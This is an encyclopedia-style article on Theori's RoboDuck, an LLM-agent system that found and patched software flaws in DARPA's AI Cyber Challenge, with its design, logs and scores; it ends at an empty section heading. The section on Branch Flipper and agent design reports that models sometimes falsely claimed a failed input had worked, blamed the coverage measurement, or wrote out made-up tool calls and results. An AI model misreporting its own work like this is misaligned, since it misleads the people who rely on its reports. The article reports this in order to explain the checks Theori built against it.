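# RoboDuck, Theori's LLM-agent system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

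## The AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's entry

RoboDuck is a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software without human help. The security company Theori built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. RoboDuck took third place and a $1.5 million prize in the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA calls this kind of program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). RoboDuck uses large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind chatbots, for most of its work, while some rival teams used them mainly to assist older methods of automated testing.

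Theori has staff in the United States and South Korea and a long record in competitive hacking. DARPA (2025) credited the company with eight wins at the capture-the-flag finals of DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In that contest, teams break into one another's programs while defending their own. Theori's players compete as The Duck, from which RoboDuck takes its name. They won four years running with teams from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of British Columbia, and the coalition then designed the 2026 contest, as Georgia Tech reported. According to Theori (2025), its staff also includes members of the team behind Mayhem, the system that won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between machines.

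### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to AIxCC

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking tournament played entirely by machines. More than 100 US entities registered, according to USENIX (2018), and DARPA cut the field to seven. In August 2016 the seven systems spent more than eight hours attacking one another's programs and patching their own. The organisers had hidden bugs in these programs, which DARPA (2016) described as "custom, never-before-analyzed software". Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million and an invitation to play against the human teams at DEF CON that same weekend. Mike Walker, who managed the programme for DARPA, said beforehand that it would be shocking if the machine finished anywhere but last.

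AIxCC kept the rule of full autonomy but used real software. The 2016 programs were binaries (compiled machine code without the source) that ran on a simplified operating system. In AIxCC, each system received the source code of open-source projects in C or Java, many of them important to infrastructure or health care. Source code makes a program easier to read, but Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) describes how the change also made the task harder. The 2016 programs were self-contained and easy to run, while an open-source project can take up a gigabyte, and an input may have to pass through network or file-system code before it reaches the flaw.

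The AIxCC systems worked separately on the same set of projects and did not attack one another. Each could call commercial LLMs, which entrants in 2016 did not have.

### How a program finds and proves a bug

Suppose a C program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user name and copies in whatever name arrives over the network. If a programmer deletes the line of code that checks whether the name fits, a 100-byte name will overwrite the 36 bytes of memory after that space. This is a buffer overflow. The program may crash or carry on with corrupted data, and an attacker who chooses those 36 bytes carefully can sometimes take control of the program.

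Deleting the length check is safe if every caller has already checked the length. Theori gives removed length checks and shortened buffers as examples of changes whose safety depends on the surrounding code, which is why just showing an LLM each change and asking for the bugs does not work.

Fuzzing looks for such a bug by running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. The faulty copy may be deep inside a project of a million lines, so the fuzzer reaches it through a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and feeds it to one part of the codebase. Testers usually also build the project with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report an error as soon as it happens. In the example, the sanitizer would stop the program at the first byte written outside the buffer, even if the program would otherwise have kept running.

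AIxCC took its build tools and harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, which has run since 2016. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS*, their paper on the winning system, that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool might notice that the copy has no length check before it and issue a warning. Such warnings are often false alarms, because the tool may miss a check elsewhere. A SARIF report is a warning in a standard file format, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. During the final, the organisers sent SARIF reports to the competing systems, which had to judge each one correct or incorrect. The systems had to judge only the flaw and location named in the report, so a warning of a buffer overflow was incorrect if that spot had no buffer overflow, even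 if there were other flaws nearby.

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. When examining the same copy, an agent might look up the functions that call it, find one that skips the length check, write a 100-byte name, run it through the harness and read the crash report. If nothing crashed, it could look for the reason and try again.

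That 100-byte input is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), meaning it reproducibly triggers the bug. It is not a working attack, since crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness. A flaw that no harness could reach earned no points, however serious, and systems did not have to show that an attacker could exploit what they found. AIxCC scores are therefore evidence of how well a system finds and repairs bugs, and only indirectly of how well it could attack.

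### The 2024 semifinal

The semifinal took place in August 2024. The organisers planted flaws in five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them and also found one real bug in SQLite3. Seven of 42 teams advanced to the final, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on the competition's official database. Each finalist received $2 million.

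Theori had assigned two employees to the project, and DARPA accepted its proposal only in May 2024. Theori says RoboDuck came first in the semifinal, with the most "achievements" and the most distinct classes of bugs. DARPA's announcement does not confirm this, since it listed the finalists alphabetically and gave no ranking.

The semifinal gave each system four hours per project, three modest computers and $100 of LLM credit. Theori estimated that running the whole Linux kernel once through the cheapest model available would have cost about $130. A system could submit a patch only for a bug it had already triggered, and it had to name the code change that introduced the bug and the sanitizer that would catch it. Zhang and colleagues note that this held back systems that wrote good patches but struggled to find bugs. In the final, the organisers accepted patches without a proof of vulnerability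 (PoV).

### The rules of the final

Three unscored rounds in April, May and June 2025 let the teams test their systems as budgets grew and deadlines shrank. The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of Microsoft Azure cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credit. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their cloud accounts when the round opened, and the systems could reach only the competition's servers, approved LLM services and whatever they needed to build and run the projects. Submissions made after a team had exhausted either budget did not count, and unspent money brought no advantage.

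Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks, drawn from 24 open-source projects that ranged from about 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million. The tasks came in two forms:

- **Full mode** (16 tasks): the system searched a whole codebase and had 12 hours.
- **Delta mode** (32 tasks): the system received one code change, had 6 hours, and scored only for bugs that the change introduced or exposed. An old flaw counted if, say, the change switched on a feature that had previously kept it out of reach.

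The tasks contained 63 challenge vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, that the organisers had placed in the code or knew were there. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past bugs without copying them, so that an LLM could not recall the answer from its training data. Systems could also score with a zero-day, a real flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, if an input to a harness triggered a crash.

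Other rules banned shortcuts. Systems were not allowed to compare a project with their own copy of the code to find the organisers' changes, or to look for signs of the organisers' writing style. Patches were not allowed to alter the harness, hide the error from the sanitizer or remove much of the program's functionality. DARPA gave the example of an unacceptable patch that fixes a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, by deleting every call that releases memory.

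### How the scoring worked

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the separate tasks. Within a task, a system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Base value | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF verdict | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Depends on its contents | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value with time. DARPA multiplied each base value by

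0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

so that an immediate submission earned the full value and one at the deadline earned half. For a SARIF verdict, the clock started when the organisers sent out the report.

After the deadline, the organisers tested each patch against every PoV that any team had submitted for the same bug, as well as the organisers' own PoVs. The patch scored only if it stopped all of them and the program still passed its functional tests. A patch that blocked only one route to a bug could therefore lose the points if a rival had found another.

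A bundle links a PoV, a patch or a SARIF report that concern the same vulnerability. Correctly linking a PoV and a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value. Correctly linking one of the organisers' SARIF reports added 1 point with a PoV alone, 2 with a patch alone and 3 with both. If any link was wrong, the bundle's value was deducted from the team's score.

Take a 12-hour task in which a system submits a PoV after 3 hours and a patch for the same bug after 6:

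- The PoV has 9 hours remaining, so it earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75.
- The patch has 6 hours remaining, so it earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5.
- A bundle linking the two earns 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125.

The total is 9.375 points. If the patch had fixed a different bug from the one the PoV triggered, the bundle would have subtracted 3.125 points instead, leaving a total of 3.125 before any penalty for inaccuracy.

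That penalty came from the accuracy multiplier, which DARPA applied to the whole score for a task:

1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate submissions. The PoV, the patch and the bundle in the example count as three accurate submissions. Adding three inaccurate submissions would lower r to 50% and the multiplier to 0.9375, reducing the 9.375 points to about 8.79.

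The following counted as inaccurate:

- a PoV that did not reproduce a crash;
- a patch that did not apply to the code, did not build, or fixed no known vulnerability;
- a surplus patch, even a working one, for a bug that another of the system's patches already fixed;
- a wrong SARIF verdict, or one that the system later replaced;
- an incorrect or duplicate bundle.

Duplicate PoVs did not affect accuracy as long as they reproduced a crash, because different routes to the same bug help in testing patches. Patches that built but failed the functional tests did not affect it either, since human developers also revise their patches after failed tests. Surplus patches did lower accuracy, and they could be hard to avoid. One bug can crash a program in many places, and a system that mistook those crashes for separate bugs might submit a patch for each. The organisers credited the smallest set of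 patches that covered everything the system had fixed and counted the rest as errors.

In the worked example, a single wrong patch would have lowered the score by only about 0.04 points, while a patch that fixed another bug earned at least 3, even at the deadline, so guessing was worthwhile even at quite poor odds. Later errors carried larger penalties. With nine wrong submissions beside the three good ones, r falls to 25% and the score to about 6.41, and a tenth would take off another 0.32. Because DARPA calculated the multiplier separately for each task, bad patches on one project did not affect the scores on the others.

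## Theori's published design and agent logs

On 8 August 2025 Theori released the code that had run in the final and published three posts about RoboDuck. Theori calls the design "LLM-first", in which language models do every part of the job and fuzzing and conventional static analysis serve as backups. Theori says it took this approach from the outset, but it had described its 2024 semifinal version as using LLMs to get more out of existing testing tools. One attraction of the approach was that the system would improve without extra work whenever the models did.

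RoboDuck's unit of work is the bug candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nothing has yet triggered. Several kinds of search produce many candidates, and two filters discard most of them. RoboDuck then tries to write both a PoV and a patch for each remaining candidate.

### Finding candidates

Some candidates come from Infer, a static-analysis tool made by Meta. Infer tracks the values that variables can take as they pass from function to function, and warns when it cannot prove an operation safe. Theori reports that about 99.9% of Infer's warnings in RoboDuck were false. Infer also missed real bugs because of faults in its own code, some of which Theori fixed. The version of RoboDuck in the final did not use Infer on Java projects.

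LLMs also read the code directly. Running agents over a whole codebase would be too expensive, so RoboDuck gives a model some code in a single prompt and takes one answer, with no tools. Two models each read the code both as single functions with little context and as large chunks of several whole files, grouped so that related functions appear together. Many of the resulting warnings were false too, but the models found several bugs that the conventional techniques missed. This search also works without building the project first, unlike almost everything else RoboDuck does.

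RoboDuck has much less code to read in delta mode, so it can use agents. One agent examines the complete code change, while another examines only the parts that the compiler uses. Theori reports far fewer false alarms in this mode than in searches of a whole codebase.

RoboDuck's fuzzing is deliberately simple. The system runs the standard OSS-Fuzz harnesses, starting from sample files that Theori collected before the competition. It groups similar crashes, and an agent describes each new crash and checks whether it matches a known candidate.

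A fuzzer changes its inputs more or less at random and keeps those that reach new code, so it can get stuck at a condition that random changes rarely satisfy. Theori built an agent called Branch Flipper for these cases. In *Branch Flipper*, Theori's Youngjoong Kim describes how the system looks for functions the fuzzer has reached that call a function it hasn't reached. More than 10,000 of these obstacles can turn up in an hour. The system first waits to see whether the fuzzer gets past them unaided, then uses a model to judge whether each remaining one can be passed, and starts with those that block the most unexplored code.

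The agent starts with an input that already reaches the obstacle. A decoder turns the input's raw bytes into named fields, and the agent writes a short Python program that produces a modified input. The system runs the modified input and tells the agent which lines of code it reached. Models sometimes claimed that a failed input had worked and that the coverage measurement was wrong, so the system requires at least one more attempt whenever the measurement shows a failure.

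In a 24-hour test on 12 projects, Branch Flipper got past the obstacle in 21 of 116 attempts, or 18%. In another ten, the agent reported success but the automatic check did not confirm it. Because the check was sometimes wrong, Kim puts the true rate between 18% and 27%. Results ranged from six successes in ten attempts on the remote-desktop program FreeRDP to none in 15 on the Java project ZooKeeper. The fuzzers had started from OSS-Fuzz's public collections of inputs, so the agent was working on code that fuzzing had not reached even with those inputs.

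### Filtering them

RoboDuck first asks a model whether a candidate is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and RoboDuck uses the probabilities of the two answers to compute a score between 0 and 1. It asks several times and averages the results to reduce random variation. This costs about $0.001 per candidate.

The highest-scoring 20% of candidates go to an agent that can look things up in the source code. The agent decides whether each candidate is a real vulnerability and, if so, adds details such as how an input might reach it. This costs about $0.50 per candidate.

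Theori says a task could produce tens of thousands of candidates. With 10,000, the costs would be:

- **Agent only:** 10,000 × $0.50 = $5,000.
- **Both stages:** 10,000 × $0.001 + 2,000 × $0.50 = $1,010.

Each team had $50,000 of LLM credit, or about $1,040 for each of the 48 scored tasks. Spending $5,000 per task would have used up the credit after ten tasks, and even $1,010 per task would have left almost nothing for PoVs and patches. RoboDuck also had a spending cap for each task.

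The first stage's value depends on how well it ranks the candidates. If 10,000 candidates all came from Infer, only about ten would be real, and a random 20% of the candidates would contain about two of them. Theori doesn't report in its posts how many real bugs the cut discards.

### Writing a PoV

Harnesses often expect their input in a complicated format, so before trying to trigger a vulnerability, an agent writes an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the right bytes. For a login program, the encoder might take a user name and a password. The agent can test it by supplying a known name and using a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory) to check that the name arrives in the right variable. RoboDuck stores the encoder and reuses it for every candidate that uses the same harness. The encoders were not always useful, and Kim shows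 one for the image library libpng that passed its input through unchanged.

Another agent, the PoV producer, then tries to trigger the bug. It cannot read the source code, so it questions a sub-agent that can, and it uses a second sub-agent to run the debugger. RoboDuck starts three PoV producers at once, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, models from 2024 and 2025. When one of them causes a crash, the system stops the other two. Running three costs more but takes less time, and the scoring rewarded speed. The fuzzers receive every input the producers try, and Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer turn one of these into a crash before the producer did.

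Kim tested this stage on 18 known bugs in five projects, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The PoV producer triggered 12 of them, or 67%. Eleven of these cost less than $0.50 each, while the six failures accounted for more than two-thirds of the spending, because a failing agent keeps trying until it runs out of turns. With Branch Flipper helping it reach the faulty function, the producer triggered 15 bugs, or 83%, and the total cost fell from $17 to $11. It triggered four bugs it had missed before and missed one it had triggered. Kim gives a single result per bug for each version, so some of the difference may be chance. The producer was given real bugs to trigger, so the test does not measure how often RoboDuck finds them.

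### Patches and SARIF reports

RoboDuck starts writing the patch and the PoV in parallel to save time. The patching agent works much like an ordinary coding assistant. When a PoV for the bug arrives, the system runs it against the patched program. If the program still crashes, the agent starts again and must write a patch that prevents that crash too.

RoboDuck could submit a patch without a PoV, because a bug can be obvious from reading the code and still be hard to reach through a harness. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck held these unproven patches for at least 45 minutes and took into account how well its earlier patches had done against PoVs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, adds that Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for each one that a PoV had confirmed. Submitting unproven patches lowered RoboDuck's accuracy in the final.

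RoboDuck also used its list of candidates to judge SARIF reports. It called a report that matched a candidate correct and any other report incorrect. If a matching candidate turned up later, RoboDuck changed the verdict to correct and lost some points. Team Atlanta, which built the winning system, and Trail of Bits called a report correct only when they had a matching PoV and otherwise gave no verdict. Unlike them, RoboDuck could earn points for spotting false reports, but it was also liable to reject a genuine report of a bug its own search had missed.

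### How Theori designed the agents

Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's work to a maze in which most paths are dead ends and every turn carries some risk of a mistake. It describes the developer's job as making the maze easier and recommends several ways to do so.

**Splitting up the task.** An agent with a narrow job has fewer ways to go wrong. Sub-agents also save space in the main agent's context window, the limited text a model can consider at once. When the PoV producer asks how a function works, it receives the answer without the dozens of searches that led to it.

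RoboDuck's code-reading agent has three main tools: one shows the definition of a function or other named item, one lists the places that refer to it, and one shows about 50 lines around a given line. If there are too many results, the tool returns an error with an instruction to narrow the search. Most of RoboDuck's agents could in principle manage with a command line and a way to write files, but a search could then return too much text. Searching the Linux source code for the word "main", for example, would return 9 megabytes, far more than an agent's context window could hold. Theori spent more time on choosing tools than on any other part of building the agents.

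RoboDuck's agents give structured answers by filling in set fields, which the rest of the system can read and check automatically. A field can also serve mainly to influence the agent. The agents that examine code changes must state what conditions would trigger each bug, so that they consider whether a harness can reach it. In Theori's example, this agent found all three flaws in a change to the web server nginx and reported no false ones.

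**Forcing tool calls.** Some models, especially small ones, stopped before finishing the task or wrote out a made-up tool call and result. About a third of RoboDuck's agents therefore have to call a tool at every step, and can finish the task only by calling a tool that ends it.

After several failed PoVs, the system told the agent to think of three possible reasons and test each one with the debugger. Some models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, kept working after they had enough information, so the system told them to finish once their context reached a certain length. Theori used these messages sparingly because they could distract an agent that was close to succeeding.

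Theori drew these lessons from watching agents fail, and the post does not compare agents with and without each measure. Theori says the main failures it had to fix were in the supporting code rather than in the agents. That code had to build unfamiliar projects, schedule thousands of simultaneous jobs and move files between machines, with no one there to restart it.

### Cases from the logs

The logs record each agent's messages, tool calls and their cost. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) discusses selected logs from practice rounds and the company's own tests. In all the cases below, the agents wrote their PoVs without help from people or fuzzers.

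**A planted backdoor in FreeRDP.** In a practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a C program of about 500,000 lines. The backdoor let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The organisers had scrambled its source to make it hard to understand, and they predicted in their notes that a PoV would be difficult to write. But scrambled code stands out in an ordinary project, and the LLM search flagged it as a backdoor. The first filter gave it the maximum score at a cost of $0.004. An agent using o4-mini traced a route to it from a harness for about $0.80, and a PoV producer then crashed the program with little difficulty.

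FreeRDP also contained an integer overflow that the organisers had not planted. In an integer overflow, the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside for it. FreeRDP's developers fixed the bug after the organisers had copied the code and after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned of the fix. Infer supplied little more than a location and a type of error. The PoV producer worked out which harness could reach the code and built up an input step by step, while the debugging sub-agent explained where each version failed and suggested corrections. When the code-reading sub-agent did not answer several questions, the producer rephrased them. The producer triggered the bug after about 40 minutes, at a cost of about $4.25.

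Theori's fuzzers never found this bug, despite running on many cores for many hours in repeated tests. RoboDuck's LLM agents identified it in several other runs but rarely triggered it.

Another practice round used SQLite, again with planted bugs. RoboDuck's agents also found many ways to crash it that the organisers had not intended. Most had no security importance, but at least two did, and SQLite's developers fixed these on 5 August 2025. Both were in code that handles zip files. One made the program write outside a buffer, and the other made it read outside one. Theori argues that a fuzzer would have struggled to find either, because triggering the read error, for example, required a valid database query containing a specially damaged zip file. RoboDuck's first patch for the write error was incomplete. The system discovered this when the PoV arrived, and the agent tried again. The patch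 for the read error passed.

In one log, the agent was trying to fix nginx and kept proposing a patch that RoboDuck could not apply. LLMs often get line numbers wrong, so RoboDuck finds the right place by comparing the patch with the surrounding code. Here similar code appeared in several places, so the match was ambiguous. The agent read more of the file and tried a more complicated patch, which also failed. It succeeded only after dividing the change into four patches.

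Theori published every PoV attempt for Apache Tika from one test run. Many were for false alarms or bugs that may have been impossible to trigger in that build. The other projects had similar numbers of attempts before Theori selected which logs to publish, and each project's attempts cost hundreds of dollars in total. In one Tika attempt, the agent tried to use a zip archive to make Tika write a file outside the intended folder. Tika handled zip files safely, so the agent switched to another archive format and another harness, and the new input worked the first time. Theori notes that this was not necessarily a security problem, although AIxCC would have awarded points for it if it triggered the sanitizer.

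These cases show that RoboDuck could sometimes turn a vague warning about a real bug into a working PoV and a patch, but they do not show how often it did so. Theori picked them from more than 100 gigabytes of logs, which its own staff had not read in full, and it had to leave out bugs that developers had not yet fixed. Even the complete set for Tika covers only one run on one project. Other researchers could measure success rates by running the released code, but Theori warns that this can easily cost $1,000 or more in under an hour. The company does not maintain the code and archived it in February 2026.

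### Comparison with the other finalists

Theori incorrectly wrote that no other team had chosen to have LLMs write PoVs directly. Zhang and colleagues examined the code that all seven finalists submitted, with at least two security experts reviewing each system, and found agents that write PoVs in five of the systems. Trail of Bits, which relied on an interview and had not seen the code, reported that AI reasoning produced about 90% of the PoVs at Fuzzing Brain, a team from Texas A&M University.

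The table follows Zhang and colleagues' account of the seven systems, in order of their final scores.

| Team | Approach | Agents write PoVs | Patches without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods side by side | Yes | No |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed workflows, with LLMs where conventional tools fall short | Yes | No |
| Theori | LLM agents working through bug candidates | Yes | Yes |
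| Fuzzing Brain | Simple architecture with 23 LLM strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering a wide range of techniques | Yes | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing and program analysis, with LLMs in supporting roles | No | No |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several LLMs for analysis and patching | No | Yes |

Theori also made a narrower claim, that only RoboDuck had a complete process for producing PoVs without fuzzing or related techniques. This is also incorrect, because Fuzzing Brain's LLMs identified candidates, filtered them and wrote the PoVs, with fuzzing as a fallback. Five of the teams used bug candidates in some form, so RoboDuck was not unique in that either.

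RoboDuck relied on its list of candidate vulnerabilities for more tasks than the other finalists did. It used the list to give work to the PoV and patching agents, judge SARIF reports and help decide which submissions to bundle. No other finalist judged SARIF reports mainly by looking for a matching candidate. If RoboDuck submitted a patch without a PoV and found one later, it could link the two and claim the bundle bonus, which Fuzzing Brain's system did not do.

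## Scores and telemetry from the final

Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4, Theori with 210.7 and the fourth team with 153.7. DARPA awarded the top three $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The 8.7-point gap between Trail of Bits and Theori, which made a $1.5 million difference in prize money, was smaller than the 12 points a team earned for one bug with an immediate PoV and patch in a correct bundle.

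Zhang and colleagues break down the totals as follows, with the penalty for inaccurate submissions already taken off each figure:

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF verdicts | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |

### The gap to second place

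Theori would have come second without the accuracy multiplier. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by DARPA programme manager Andrew Carney, lists the scores before this penalty, which add up to 227.0 for Theori and 220.0 for Trail of Bits. The multiplier lowered Theori's score by 16.3 points, the most of any team, and Trail of Bits' by 0.6. Even with half the penalty, Theori would have finished just short of second place.

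RoboDuck had 34 accurate PoVs out of 55 counted (61.8%) and 20 accurate patches out of 63 (31.7%). Trail of Bits had 28 accurate PoVs out of 31 and 19 accurate patches out of 24. RoboDuck therefore produced more working PoVs and patches than Trail of Bits, but it also produced 43 inaccurate patches, compared with five from Trail of Bits.

Team Atlanta estimated Theori's penalty at 9.6% by applying the multiplier formula to Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4%. The actual penalty was 7.2%, because DARPA calculated the multiplier separately for each task. Zhang and colleagues found that most of RoboDuck's invalid submissions came in bursts on a few tasks.

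They suggest that the bursts probably came from generating patches in parallel without enough deduplication, but they did not test this. If several candidates describe the same bug or false alarm, RoboDuck can submit a patch for each.

The other teams' results are consistent with this. Four systems worked out a small set of patches that covered all their PoVs before submitting anything, and their accuracy ranged from 75% to 100%. RoboDuck, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse did not do this, and their accuracy ranged from 23% to 33%. However, these three were also the only systems that submitted patches without a PoV, so either difference could explain their lower accuracy. Two of the seven teams submitted only three or four patches each.

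Withholding patches that had no PoV might not have helped Theori. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches of this kind. Together they were worth between 9 and 18 points before the penalty, while Theori lost 16.3 points to all its errors combined.

Teams had little time to adapt to the final rules on duplicates. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls that the organisers announced them only after the third practice round. The team then added a check that ran each patch against the crashes attributed to other bugs. If two patches each stopped the other's crashes, the system submitted only one. The team had earlier tried using an LLM to group crashes, but the LLM sometimes merged different bugs.

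RoboDuck's PoVs also earned fewer points for speed. Before the penalty, accurate PoVs averaged 1.71 points each for Theori and 1.87 for Trail of Bits. Under the scoring formula, this means the average Theori PoV counted as arriving 29% of the way through a task, compared with 13% for Trail of Bits. Duplicates may explain some of this delay, because lkmidas says that only the last of several PoVs for the same bug counted. RoboDuck's patches arrived earlier than Trail of Bits' patches, on average 16% of the way through a task compared with 22%.

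### The gap to first place

Theori finished 182 points behind Team Atlanta. About 166 of these came from C projects and only 16 from Java.

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. According to Zhang and colleagues, RoboDuck's score stopped rising after the fourth phase and Trail of Bits' after the third, while Team Atlanta kept scoring throughout. They conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap between the teams.

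RoboDuck's SARIF results also suggest that it stopped early. The organisers sent seven SARIF reports in the second phase and six more in the last two phases. Zhang and colleagues count seven SARIF submissions from RoboDuck but report an accuracy of 62.5%, which fits five correct out of eight and is impossible with seven. RoboDuck may have judged all seven second-phase reports and changed one verdict, which would bring the total to eight because a replaced verdict counted as an extra error. Five correct verdicts, worth at most 1 point each, would also fit the 4.97 points it earned before the penalty.

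The most likely trigger is a third-phase task that covered all of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses, and a single build takes up 20.9 GB. Zhang and colleagues put the task's disk requirement at about 1 TB, roughly the size of 47 such builds. RoboDuck needed many builds of each project, including one for each sanitizer and each attempted patch. Theori had given it a fixed set of machines for this work to make the unsupervised system more predictable, so it may have had no way to add space when the disks filled up.

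RoboDuck may have made this worse by not cleaning up finished tasks. Its telemetry, the activity records it sent to the organisers, shows that it was still making LLM calls for first-phase tasks during the third phase. If it also kept those tasks' files, it would have had less space for Wireshark.

Zhang and colleagues call these explanations only the "most likely hypotheses". Teams chose which telemetry to upload, so the record is incomplete. RoboDuck kept scoring in the fourth phase, so if Wireshark did cause it to stop, the effect was delayed. The evidence is better for Lacrosse, whose own team traced its failure to a scheduling machine that ran out of memory. Members of Team Atlanta and other finalist teams helped write the study, but it used the organisers' database and let each team review what was written about it.

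The early stop cannot explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues list only eight of the 63 challenge vulnerabilities in the last three phases: six in Wireshark, one in the compression tool xz and one in the Java logging library Log4j. All the zero-days they list came from earlier phases. Perfect, immediate submissions for those eight flaws and the six late SARIF reports would have earned 111 points. Team Atlanta must therefore have led Theori by at least 70 points at the end of the fourth phase.

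Some of that earlier lead may also have come from Wireshark, which had six more challenge vulnerabilities in the third phase. Team Atlanta says its system did especially well on this project while others struggled. The organisers made most of the Wireshark flaws easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test patching and deduplication. Points there depended heavily on whether a system could handle a huge project, and less on how cleverly it searched for bugs.

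Bundles account for 86 points of the gap between Team Atlanta and Theori, more than any other category. Team Atlanta had 35 correct bundles to Theori's 17. Eight of Team Atlanta's bundles also linked a SARIF report, which added about 22 points, compared with only one of RoboDuck's.

Team Atlanta put reliability first and built three separate bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others. RoboDuck managed all its work from a single Python process, although nothing published shows that this process failed.

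Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that its system would refuse to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had just added "ossfuzz" to the project names in a test. The team fixed the rule in time, though the project names in the final did not contain the word. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, even though lkmidas says the team had put stability ahead of new ideas because it feared a breakdown two or three days into the round.

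### Java results and the limits of a single run

The Java results allow a fairer comparison, because 22 of the 23 Java challenge vulnerabilities came in the first two phases, before RoboDuck or Trail of Bits stopped scoring. RoboDuck earned the most points for Java PoVs, with 31.6, compared with 29.7 for Fuzzing Brain, 27.0 for Team Atlanta and 21.3 for Trail of Bits. Its total Java score was 106.3, close to Team Atlanta's 122.1 and far above Trail of Bits' 63.8.

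These results offer some support for Theori's approach. RoboDuck and Fuzzing Brain, which could both produce PoVs without fuzzing, took the top two places for Java PoVs, and RoboDuck did so without Infer.

But RoboDuck's 4.6-point lead over Team Atlanta on Java PoVs was partly luck. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task for Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Seven of the 23 Java vulnerabilities were in POI, and Team Atlanta would have erased the lead by promptly submitting PoVs for three of them.

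Each system also had only one scored run. LLM agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, as Theori's did with the integer overflow in FreeRDP. Without repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance, a gap of 8.7 points is almost no evidence of whether Theori's design was better or worse than Trail of Bits'.

The systems also differed in their models, fuzzers, spending and supporting code, and the scoreboard does not separate bugs found by LLMs from those found by fuzzing. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Tyler Nighswander, who led Theori's team, told reporters RoboDuck would still function without its non-AI parts. Testing that would require running the system on the same tasks with those parts switched off. But the final showed that a system built mainly around LLM agents could find and patch bugs in unfamiliar projects for days without human help.

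### Theori's bug count and spending

Theori (2025) said in its press release that RoboDuck had found 34 vulnerabilities, including zero-days. This matches the 34 accurate PoVs in Zhang and colleagues' count, which leaves out duplicates. Trail of Bits reported 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches, which also match the study's figures. Most of the 34 vulnerabilities were ones the organisers had planted or already knew about, although Theori's release describes them as flaws in "real-world software".

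The release doesn't give the number of patches or zero-days. Theori made 20 accurate patches, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. The awards DARPA announced in August 2025 give a rough range for the zero-days. Theori won the award for finding the most real flaws in Java projects, and Team Atlanta won the award for finding the most overall. Team Atlanta counted three of its own in Java and three in C, so Theori probably found between four and six.

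RoboDuck cost $31,800 to run in the final, less than a quarter of its budget. Theori spent $20,300 of this on cloud computing and $11,500 on LLMs. About $8,200 of the LLM spending went to OpenAI and $3,100 to Anthropic, mostly for models released in 2025. Trail of Bits calculated the cost per point as $151 for Theori, $181 for itself and $263 for Team Atlanta. Carney gave Theori an award for spending the least per vulnerability patched. Total spending per accurate patch was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta.

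RoboDuck's bill was low partly because it stopped early and made no more LLM calls. Team Atlanta kept working and spending through the later phases, which included six Wireshark tasks. Trail of Bits' system stopped scoring even earlier than RoboDuck, so its $181 per point is the fairer comparison with Theori's $151.

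## Baseline tests and field reports on AI in cyber attack and defence

### Totals for all seven teams

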